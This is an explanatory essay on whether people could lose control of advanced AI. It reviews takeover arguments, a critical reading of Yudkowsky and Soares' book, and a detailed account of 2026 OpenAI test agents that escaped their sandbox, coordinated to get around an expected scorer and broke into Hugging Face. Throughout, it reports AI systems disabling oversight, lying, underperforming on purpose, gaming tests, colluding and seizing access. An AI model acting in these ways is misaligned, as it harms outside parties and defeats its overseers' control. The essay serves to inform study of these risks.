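# Could people lose control of advanced AI? The arguments in 2026 and the time forecasters think is left

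## What loss of control means and how the argument runs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to outperform people at most mental work, including running companies, armies and governments. Power could then lie with the systems, with the few firms or officials who direct them, or with humanity at large, as it does now, though unevenly. Researchers call the first outcome loss of control. The decades-old debate about this possibility revived in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down. According to the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools such as a computer or a web browser) could be able to seize the internet if developers did not spend longer on safeguards.

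### Definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The second condition excludes most of what goes wrong with AI today. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin him. Nobody had intended this, but the developer could still change or withdraw the chatbot.

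Other definitions are looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the literature for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and found no consensus on a definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not clearly require that the loss be irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that deviates from its operators' rules. The claim that loss of control has already happened can therefore be true under the bill but false under the Safety Report. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation" for events that people contain easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that they can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control for permanent events of the utmost severity, such as human extinction.

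Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. An AI takeover is loss of control caused by AI systems seizing power in pursuit of their own goals. Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of the power to decide their future, whether or not they survive. Extinction is the death of everyone.

Each of these can occur without some of the others. People can lose control without a takeover if governments and firms keep handing decisions to AI systems until they can no longer manage without them. The Safety Report calls this "passive" loss of control and concentrates on the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both and adds that people might release a highly autonomous system on purpose. A takeover can leave people alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*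 (2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control might leave humanity permanently marginal rather than extinct. Disempowerment can happen even if the AI obeys perfectly. A ruler whose AI soldiers and administrators follow every order no longer needs anyone's consent, so everyone else loses their say. Nearly everyone could also die without any AI system seeking power. In one story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), rival states give their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, and the fleets escalate a border violation into a world war.

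### Origins

Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. He said this in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, and pointed to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that Butler's machines never take control. The statistician I. J. Good described how machines might come to surpass people in a paper that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them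 how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed the subject at length. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Critch and Tsimerman describe as the three most cited AI researchers in history.

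### How developers make a frontier model

Good and Turing wrote about machines in the abstract, but the present worry owes much to how developers now build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building one. Developers first gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model typically has to predict the next fragment of a text, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" contains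 a wide range of information but has had little training in carrying out requests.

The most important post-training method here is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, developers score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The scores can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is right. Developers then turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, a browser or a computer to operate.

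Developers choose a model's training examples and scoring rule, and they can describe the behavior they want, but they do not write goals into the model at any stage. The training algorithm produces whatever weights score well. Researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly and cannot read a list of goals from the weights.

This leaves room for two kinds of error, and the Safety Report gives an experiment for each. First, the scoring rule may poorly represent what the developers want ("goal misspecification"). When researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers, the systems became better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct without becoming better at answering correctly. Second, the model may learn the wrong goal even if the rule is sound ("goal misgeneralisation"). Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a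 coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical scores during training, so the researchers could not have used the scores to determine which goal the agent had learned.

Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drew a parallel with evolution in a March 2022 talk. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people do not value that for its own sake. They value food, sex and status, which used to go along with it, and they use condoms to have sex without having children. The analogy and the coin experiment both show that selecting for a result can produce an agent with a different aim, but not how often this will happen in much larger models or how harmful the aims will be. The Safety Report finds the evidence insufficient to tell how today's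 tendencies would scale.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting an AI takeover needs four claims:

1. AI systems become able to overpower people.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People fail to notice this, or to correct it, in time.
4. Developers build and deploy such systems anyway.

Writers divide the argument differently. Carlsmith uses six steps, including the claims that dangerous systems will become possible by 2070 and that their failures will grow until humanity as a whole loses power. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use only two steps, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then identify four main ways humanity might survive, which correspond to denying the four claims above.

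**Overpowering people.** Anyone who denies that AI will become able to overpower people has to expect a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues collect the reasons for expecting one. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities, with no single scale on which a machine could rise far above people. Planning may never emerge from larger language models, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued, and developers may run short of human-made data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems could speed up progress by improving AI systems. They add that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Millions of systems of merely human ability might be enough if they were in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons. If that is right, a plateau would protect people only if it set in at or below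 human level. The objections about planning and data also look more like reasons for delay than for a permanent halt, so they are stronger over the next twenty years than over the few thousand years the paper considers.

The Safety Report lists the abilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, including hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans without help and resisting attempts to shut it down. Based on evidence from before December 2025, it judged that systems fell well short. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* said the evidence still concerned component abilities, and found no proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

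**Unintended goals.** Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence by comparing an employee who cleverly steals the firm's money with one who gives a bad presentation. The thief has skill but uses it for the wrong end, and only this kind of failure grows more dangerous as ability grows. A critic can argue on two grounds that it won't occur. The first is that developers may succeed at alignment, which means making systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Carlsmith doesn't require perfect alignment, only that a system not seek power in the situations it actually meets. The second is that AI systems may have no lasting goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods as a separate precondition. Carlsmith expects developers to create systems with lasting goals deliberately, because a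 system that can run a company or complete a long project is very valuable.

Instrumental convergence, the claim that most long-range goals give reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down, is meant to explain why an AI system with an odd goal would try to take power. Cappelen and colleagues add that people and AI systems would compete for scarce resources, and that people's plans to control the systems would also cause conflict. One critic objected that none of this shows the conflict would be destructive, since even powerful parties can deter one another. Cappelen and colleagues responded that they doubt people could deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Their reply works only if the gap in power is very large, so the dispute depends on how capable the systems become.

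**Failure to notice or correct.** A capable system with the wrong goal might work against the people trying to fix it, whereas a crashed plane, Carlsmith observes, does nothing to hinder the clean-up. People who reject this third claim believe that oversight can reliably detect such systems and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues object that oversight must become more reliable as systems become more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable any safety mechanism can be.

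The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites laboratory experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment. The instruction in the first case encouraged the behaviour, and models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught. That is somewhat reassuring about present oversight, though researchers can count only the cases they detect.

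**Building and deploying anyway.** The most sweeping way to prevent this is a lasting ban. Cappelen and colleagues consider banning systems more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or even artificial computation. They think it would be hard to persuade the world that the threat is real, and harder to hold back competitors who each gain by continuing. But they mention the treaties on chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning as possible models. A more modest approach is to let development continue but restrict what the systems can access. Stix and colleagues, for example, advise giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. Competition makes this harder too, because safeguards take time and money. Developers need not be reckless for the claim to hold. A company may deploy a misaligned system in good faith because its tests found nothing wrong, in which case the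 deployment is mostly a result of failed oversight.

The argument needs all four claims, so its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first holds, and so on. Someone who gives each claim 80 per cent arrives at about 41 per cent, and someone who gives each 50 per cent arrives at about 6 per cent. Moderate disagreements about the claims thus become large disagreements about the whole argument. Cappelen and colleagues compare the four ways of surviving to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice without a hole in the wrong place is enough. This is comforting only if the holes are independent, and they may not be, because a race between companies can both hurry deployment and shorten testing.

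### Accidental and intended mass death

AI could also kill most people in ways that the four claims do not describe. Critch, a computer scientist, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, sort these into five groups by who, if anyone, meant to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems or no one. They illustrate each group with a story but give no probabilities.

In the accidental story, robots gain legal rights and eventually produce and consume nearly everything. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it, and most people starve. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related "accumulative" path, in which AI slowly weakens economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. It contrasts this with the "decisive" path of open takeover.

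Critch and Tsimerman's example for states is the war between drone fleets. They class it as intentional, although no government wants to kill everyone, because they borrow a rule from homicide law under which intent to kill some people extends to everyone who dies as a result. For institutions, they imagine a robotics company at war with governments that releases a pathogen, keeps the vaccine for its staff and tries to use the vaccine to bargain. For individuals, they imagine terrorists who rehearse killing humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works.

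Only the last story is a takeover, in which AI acts on its own intent. An AI system that runs a social media service wants to secure its own survival. It bribes and intimidates an employee of another company into giving it access to a more general system, and together the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. After a war, the survivors live pleasantly under AI rule until the systems no longer need human workers. The systems then use living things, including people, as raw material. Perfect alignment would prevent this outcome, but it would not stop the robotics company, whose machines already do exactly what they are told.

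## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case for expecting an AI takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000. Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, that Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a superintelligence and only later began to warn against one.

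*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's. It does not say when this will happen, and its warning is not about existing systems. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, lists its reasons for expecting that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence: some AI companies plan to and would profit from it, AI systems could take over AI research, and no law of physics prevents silicon chips from matching the brain.

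### How training produces goals

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that nobody writes a model's goals into its weights. They say developers grow AI rather than craft it. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares gave the example of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Musk found it too "woke", but there was no line of code to correct, so its developers tried to retrain it, and Grok began to call itself Mecha-Hitler.

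Collier doubts that the way developers build today's models matters as much as the book suggests. In 2006, Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien values, even though he assumed that programmers would write it by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change abruptly as it improved itself. If that argument is sound, the method developers use makes little difference.

The book then argues that training AI to succeed produces systems that want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, says a system wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in this sense. Training on hard tasks should strengthen such behaviour, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle scores badly. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also in the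 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease without much persistence, but they think a cure for ageing would take a dogged and strategic system. They also point to a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. The server o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 got into the software running the test and started the server with a command that revealed the secret it was meant to find. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems in general, not to hack.

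One objection is that a system can work out which action would produce a result without having any tendency to produce it. Defenders of the book's view reply that nobody can write out a complete plan for something like a long series of biological experiments, so whatever runs the experiments must keep correcting course towards the goal. Companies also build agents on purpose, so this step in the argument is one of the less disputed. But o1's persistence served the task it had been given, whereas an AI would endanger humanity only if it had goals that outlast its task.

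Such goals also have to differ from what the developers wanted. In the supplement's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may have come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks. Any of these preferences leads to a red barn during training but to something else when the AI has more options. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, try to narrow down the possible motives. For a coding agent, they draw a graph of what causes reward, such as passing test cases, and use it to predict which patterns of thought training will favour. Several motives remain possible, but this is a more specific answer than the "Who knows!" that Yudkowsky and Soares give.

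### The evolution analogy

The book's main evidence that AI goals will diverge is human evolution, the parallel Carlsmith drew with his condom example. Its other examples include taste and sperm banks. A taste for sugar and fat led early humans to nourishing food but now leads people to eat Oreos. Sperm banks offer some men the chance to have hundreds of children, but few men try to donate.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll about a hypothetical offer. For one dollar, a million children around the world would each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. They count this as equivalent to 21,739 children, but the figure should be about twice that, because a child takes 23 chromosomes from each parent. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 per cent refused the offer. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the result too seriously, since the offer came from a "shady superbeing"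 and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample.

The analogy is also their answer to people who find today's chatbots reassuring. Someone watching early humans could have believed that they cared about reproduction, or about other things that happened to lead to it. Either way, cleverer humans would be expected to have more children, so seeing this happen could not show which belief was right. Soares thinks the good behaviour of chatbots is uninformative for the same reason. He learns more from their failures, such as encouraging a user's delusions even though they answer correctly when asked how to treat someone with delusions.

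Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks for himself on this, objects that pessimists count the failures and ignore the successes. Many people became more worried in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist. He argues that they should have become less worried when later chatbots did not do this. Collier similarly points out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, yet open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. Carlsmith is right that if strange behaviour is evidence for strange drives, its absence must be evidence against them. But that evidence is weaker if the systems behave differently when nobody is testing them, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a former evaluator who says that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them.

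AI training also differs from evolution in what it adjusts. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a model, adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would have affected the score. Natural selection can only act on genes, which in turn build a brain. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and argue that this limit helped to make people decent. Early humans benefited from looking like good friends, but the genome had no room for complete instructions on how to fake friendship, so the simplest solution was to make people who really were friendly. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it relies less on that shortcut. The difference could also help developers, though, because adjusting every weight gives them more ways to shape what a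 model does.

Kraus points out, and Carlsmith agrees, that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check on it, or devised test cases. An experimenter who gave early humans unlimited sugar would soon have discovered their sweet tooth, and Soares himself says that their enthusiasm for honeycomb would have been a hint. In this respect AI training is more like dog breeding, where someone watches the animals and chooses which ones to keep.

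*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues against using evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection only slightly shifts the traits of the next generation. Humans advanced suddenly once they could pass on what they had learned. AI training does not have this limitation to begin with, so AI cannot make a similar leap by overcoming it.

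A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, defends the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to study it, and the comparison supports the claim that goals which fit the training conditions can diverge from the training target once a creature has new options. But it gives little reason to think that developers could not discover the mismatch before that happens, because evolution involved no search for one.

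### What models learn from human text

Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it directly. Language models do learn concepts such as honesty and harm from human text, so Carlsmith thinks training may be able to give them motives based on those concepts. Collier adds that the failures so far have had quite human explanations. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people using the product.

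Yudkowsky and Soares take up this objection in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier ...*. They agree that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but say that this doesn't help much. They compare the problem to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still fail. This comparison is weak, because monkeys type at random and developers do not choose a model's motives at random. A better argument is that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk, so it can also predict what a kind person will say without becoming kind. Researchers would have to find out by experiment whether a model could still lack kind motives after extensive training in acting kindly.

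Carlsmith finds it plausible that future systems will have strange motives. He cites a transcript in which an OpenAI model, while considering whether to cheat on a test, repeats garbled phrases about "illusions" and "watchers". He disagrees with the book mainly about what would follow from such motives.

### Instrumental convergence

The argument that an AI with a strange goal could be dangerous depends on instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom gave the claim its present name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He combined it with the thesis that a system with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would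 not by itself make a system kinder.

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture. It has a 50 per cent chance of success with its present computers and an 80 per cent chance with ten times as many. If its operators switch it off, it has no chance. The system therefore has reason to stay on and get more computers, although it values neither for its own sake. The same would be true if its goal were to make paperclips or breed orchids.

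Suppose the system can get more computers only by stealing them, and the operators will switch it off if they notice. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, theft gives the system a 64 per cent chance of finding its proof (0.8 × 0.8), which is better than the 50 per cent it has with its current computers. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, theft gives it only a 40 per cent chance, so it does better not to steal. The two options are equal when the chance of detection is 37.5 per cent. Instrumental convergence therefore gives an AI a reason to seek power, but good oversight can outweigh it. Carlsmith makes this objection to the book, which suggests that an AI with many drives will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy and so will want to take over. He argues that if takeover is risky or has other drawbacks, a slight interest in it may not be enough.

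Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour keeps more options open for most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose a system can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. In three quarters of the ways to assign four different values to these states, the best state is one that requires staying on. If staying on offered 99 final states instead of three, the figure would be 99 per cent.

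The theorem concerns perfect optimisers, although later work by Turner and Tadepalli extended it to some less perfect decision-makers. More importantly, it is based on counting all possible goals, whereas training favours some goals over others. It would have little bearing on a system that had learned in training to prefer being off when its operators wanted it off. The theorem also defines "power" as having options, so staying switched on counts as power even if the system harms nobody.

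### Is partial alignment enough?

Instrumental convergence applies to good goals too. Carlsmith notes that a system with perfect values would also have reason to resist shutdown, since it could do more good if it kept running. He thinks the book's argument is a version of an older one, which assumes that an AI will become an all-powerful ruler, so that any flaw in its values could ruin everything.

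Developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that small flaws in a system's motives would make it lose this property. He draws a comparison with image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no human would make, yet the same classifier labels most ordinary new pictures reasonably well. Likewise, an AI could behave strangely in some situations without seizing power in the ones that matter.

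Carlsmith suggests that a corrigible system could refuse certain actions, as an honest person refuses to lie even when one lie now would prevent five later. But a capable system with a long-range goal may search for a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover. He accepts that the prohibitions would have to be broad enough to prevent this, but is not convinced that this is so hard.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more doubtful. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that an AI that accepts correction must have "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities", and that this looks hard to maintain as the AI grows more capable. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they say that alignment need not be perfect, but that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time may still have motives that lead to catastrophe. They imagine a superintelligence that has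 every human value except a liking for novelty, and so would make people repeat the same "best" day for ever.

That example is about a ruler that nobody can overrule, and it does not show that a slightly flawed assistant would become one. The central disagreement is whether systems can remain corrigible as they become more capable, and neither side has more than suggestive evidence.

### Would a superintelligence spare people?

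Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a superintelligence escaped correction, people would die as a side effect of its plans, not because it hated them. They argue that a world full of flourishing people is unlikely to be the most efficient means to some unrelated goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose any fight with a superintelligent AI, as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army. Computer chips switch much faster than neurons fire, and an AI could copy itself within minutes. In the book's three-chapter story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. Kraus replies that better security at AI companies and biological laboratories could block several of these steps, and that other AI systems could watch for signs of trouble. He also finds it implausible that the company behind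 Sable does no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep the other AI systems on their side either, and that these systems could cooperate against humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would learn from its training text to care about people even a little. A little might be enough, because a superintelligence could command so many resources that a billionth of them would support a good life for everyone. But even if an AI did care about people, they say, there are many ways of caring and few of them are good. The AI might edit people to suit its other tastes, freeze human morality as it was in the 2020s, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

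This reply shows that a small amount of concern would not guarantee a good future. But people remain alive in several of the futures on their list, so the reply is a better argument for disempowerment than for the extinction claimed in the book's title.

### The claim that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot learn from failures with superintelligence as they usually do, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides AI development at the point where AI systems become able to kill everyone if they prefer to. Developers can safely test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

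The book compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Giving him pretend power over a town first would be a poor test, since the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. Developers might trick a weak AI into believing that it could take over, and train it not to try. But they need to worry about a stronger AI that wouldn't fall for the trick. A theory of how AI minds change as they grow could in principle predict how that AI would behave, but the first real test of the theory would carry the same risk. Newton's mechanics passed countless tests and still fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the signs of a problem were small anomalies such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

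Collier thinks this argument depends on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book barely defends. If progress is continuous, today's systems resemble tomorrow's, and developers get more than one chance to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their case depends on speed. As a participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* put it, continuous motion between two points "does not change the need to generalize across them".

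The need remains, but how hard it is to meet depends on how much changes between the last safe test and the first dangerous situation. A developer who has watched ten similar generations of models is in a better position than one whose model became far more intelligent overnight. Carlsmith therefore recommends keeping a system's abilities fixed while gradually giving it more freedom. Someone who had to entrust a person with a dangerous job, he says, would not want to give that person a mind-altering intelligence drug on the same day. He admits that an intelligence explosion could make it impossible to keep the two changes separate, and that test results are weak evidence if the system is deceiving the testers.

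Kraus also suggests that weaker AI systems could help solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus grants the risk but sees no way to rule out systems capable enough to help and safe enough to use. The "one try" argument shows that success in the laboratory cannot prove a superintelligence safe, but researchers may still learn something useful there.

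### Possible, likely or nearly certain

The book makes a good case that disaster is possible, and none of the objections rules it out. Training can produce unintended goals, many goals give a system reason to seek power, and the system might behave well only while it is weak.

Near certainty requires each step of the argument to be almost certain. If there are five steps, they must hold with an average probability of about 99.6 per cent each, given the ones before, to produce an overall risk of 98 per cent. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* attributes a figure above 98 per cent to Yudkowsky and argues that it is unjustified, although it also considers takeover plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that ignorance does not make the odds even, because very few of the possible outcomes are good and developers cannot steer towards them. That would be a strong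 reply if safety required exactly the right values. But if a corrigible assistant with odd motives is safe enough, more outcomes are acceptable, and Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that developers will fail to reach one.

How likely disaster is depends on questions the book does not settle, especially how quickly AI will improve and how well developers will use the time they have. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, told Rodriguez in an interview that he expects takeover and extinction by default, but gives humanity roughly a 25 to 30 per cent chance of a better future. People can also support the international ban on superintelligence research that Yudkowsky and Soares propose without sharing their confidence. Kraus thinks that confidence is premature, but considers even a small chance of extinction arguably too high.

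## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 700 agents took part, and nobody had told them to do either. OpenAI's o1 had done something similar in 2024, when it got into the software running a broken hacking test, but it acted alone and attacked only the test itself.

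On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed account in a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

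### The test and the early warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another.

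About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with safeguards. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some work for days.

Many of the tasks had no solution. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. An agent that rarely gives up and has days to work on an impossible task will try many other things.

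OpenAI had seen this behaviour before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents in an internal software-download service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic disabled the download service. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator rights over the service, took it offline and blocked the route they had used. The leaders responsible for the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before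 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

### The message board

Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message in the new copy of the download service, asking other agents for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

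Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, most of what they did over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around the check they expected.

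The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large budget of computing time sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some groups tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter the transcripts or learn how the scorer worked. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. The organisation still had flaws. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

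Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that did them. Agents volunteered for these or gave in to pressure from recruiters, who argued that losing one run would help hundreds of others. OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this led the model to do the same through channels OpenAI had not provided.

### The attack and its discovery

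The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for data from other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one of them gained access to users' accounts, and early on 11 July it became able to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at this stage took part. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later the group had administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, took some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

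Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process stopped them, but they do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had told the police but did not know whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

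OpenAI discovered its models' role in the Hugging Face breach while investigating an attack on its own systems. On 19 July an alert led staff to agents that had taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files these agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of those logins after the attack on its systems. OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

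OpenAI stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and rebuilt the systems the agents had controlled. On 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version in use. On 25 July OpenAI also stopped all training of the research model and the models derived from it. People regained control fairly quickly once they knew they had lost it, but the agents had posted their first message on the main board eleven days before the alert on 19 July.

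### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gives the same explanation and quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

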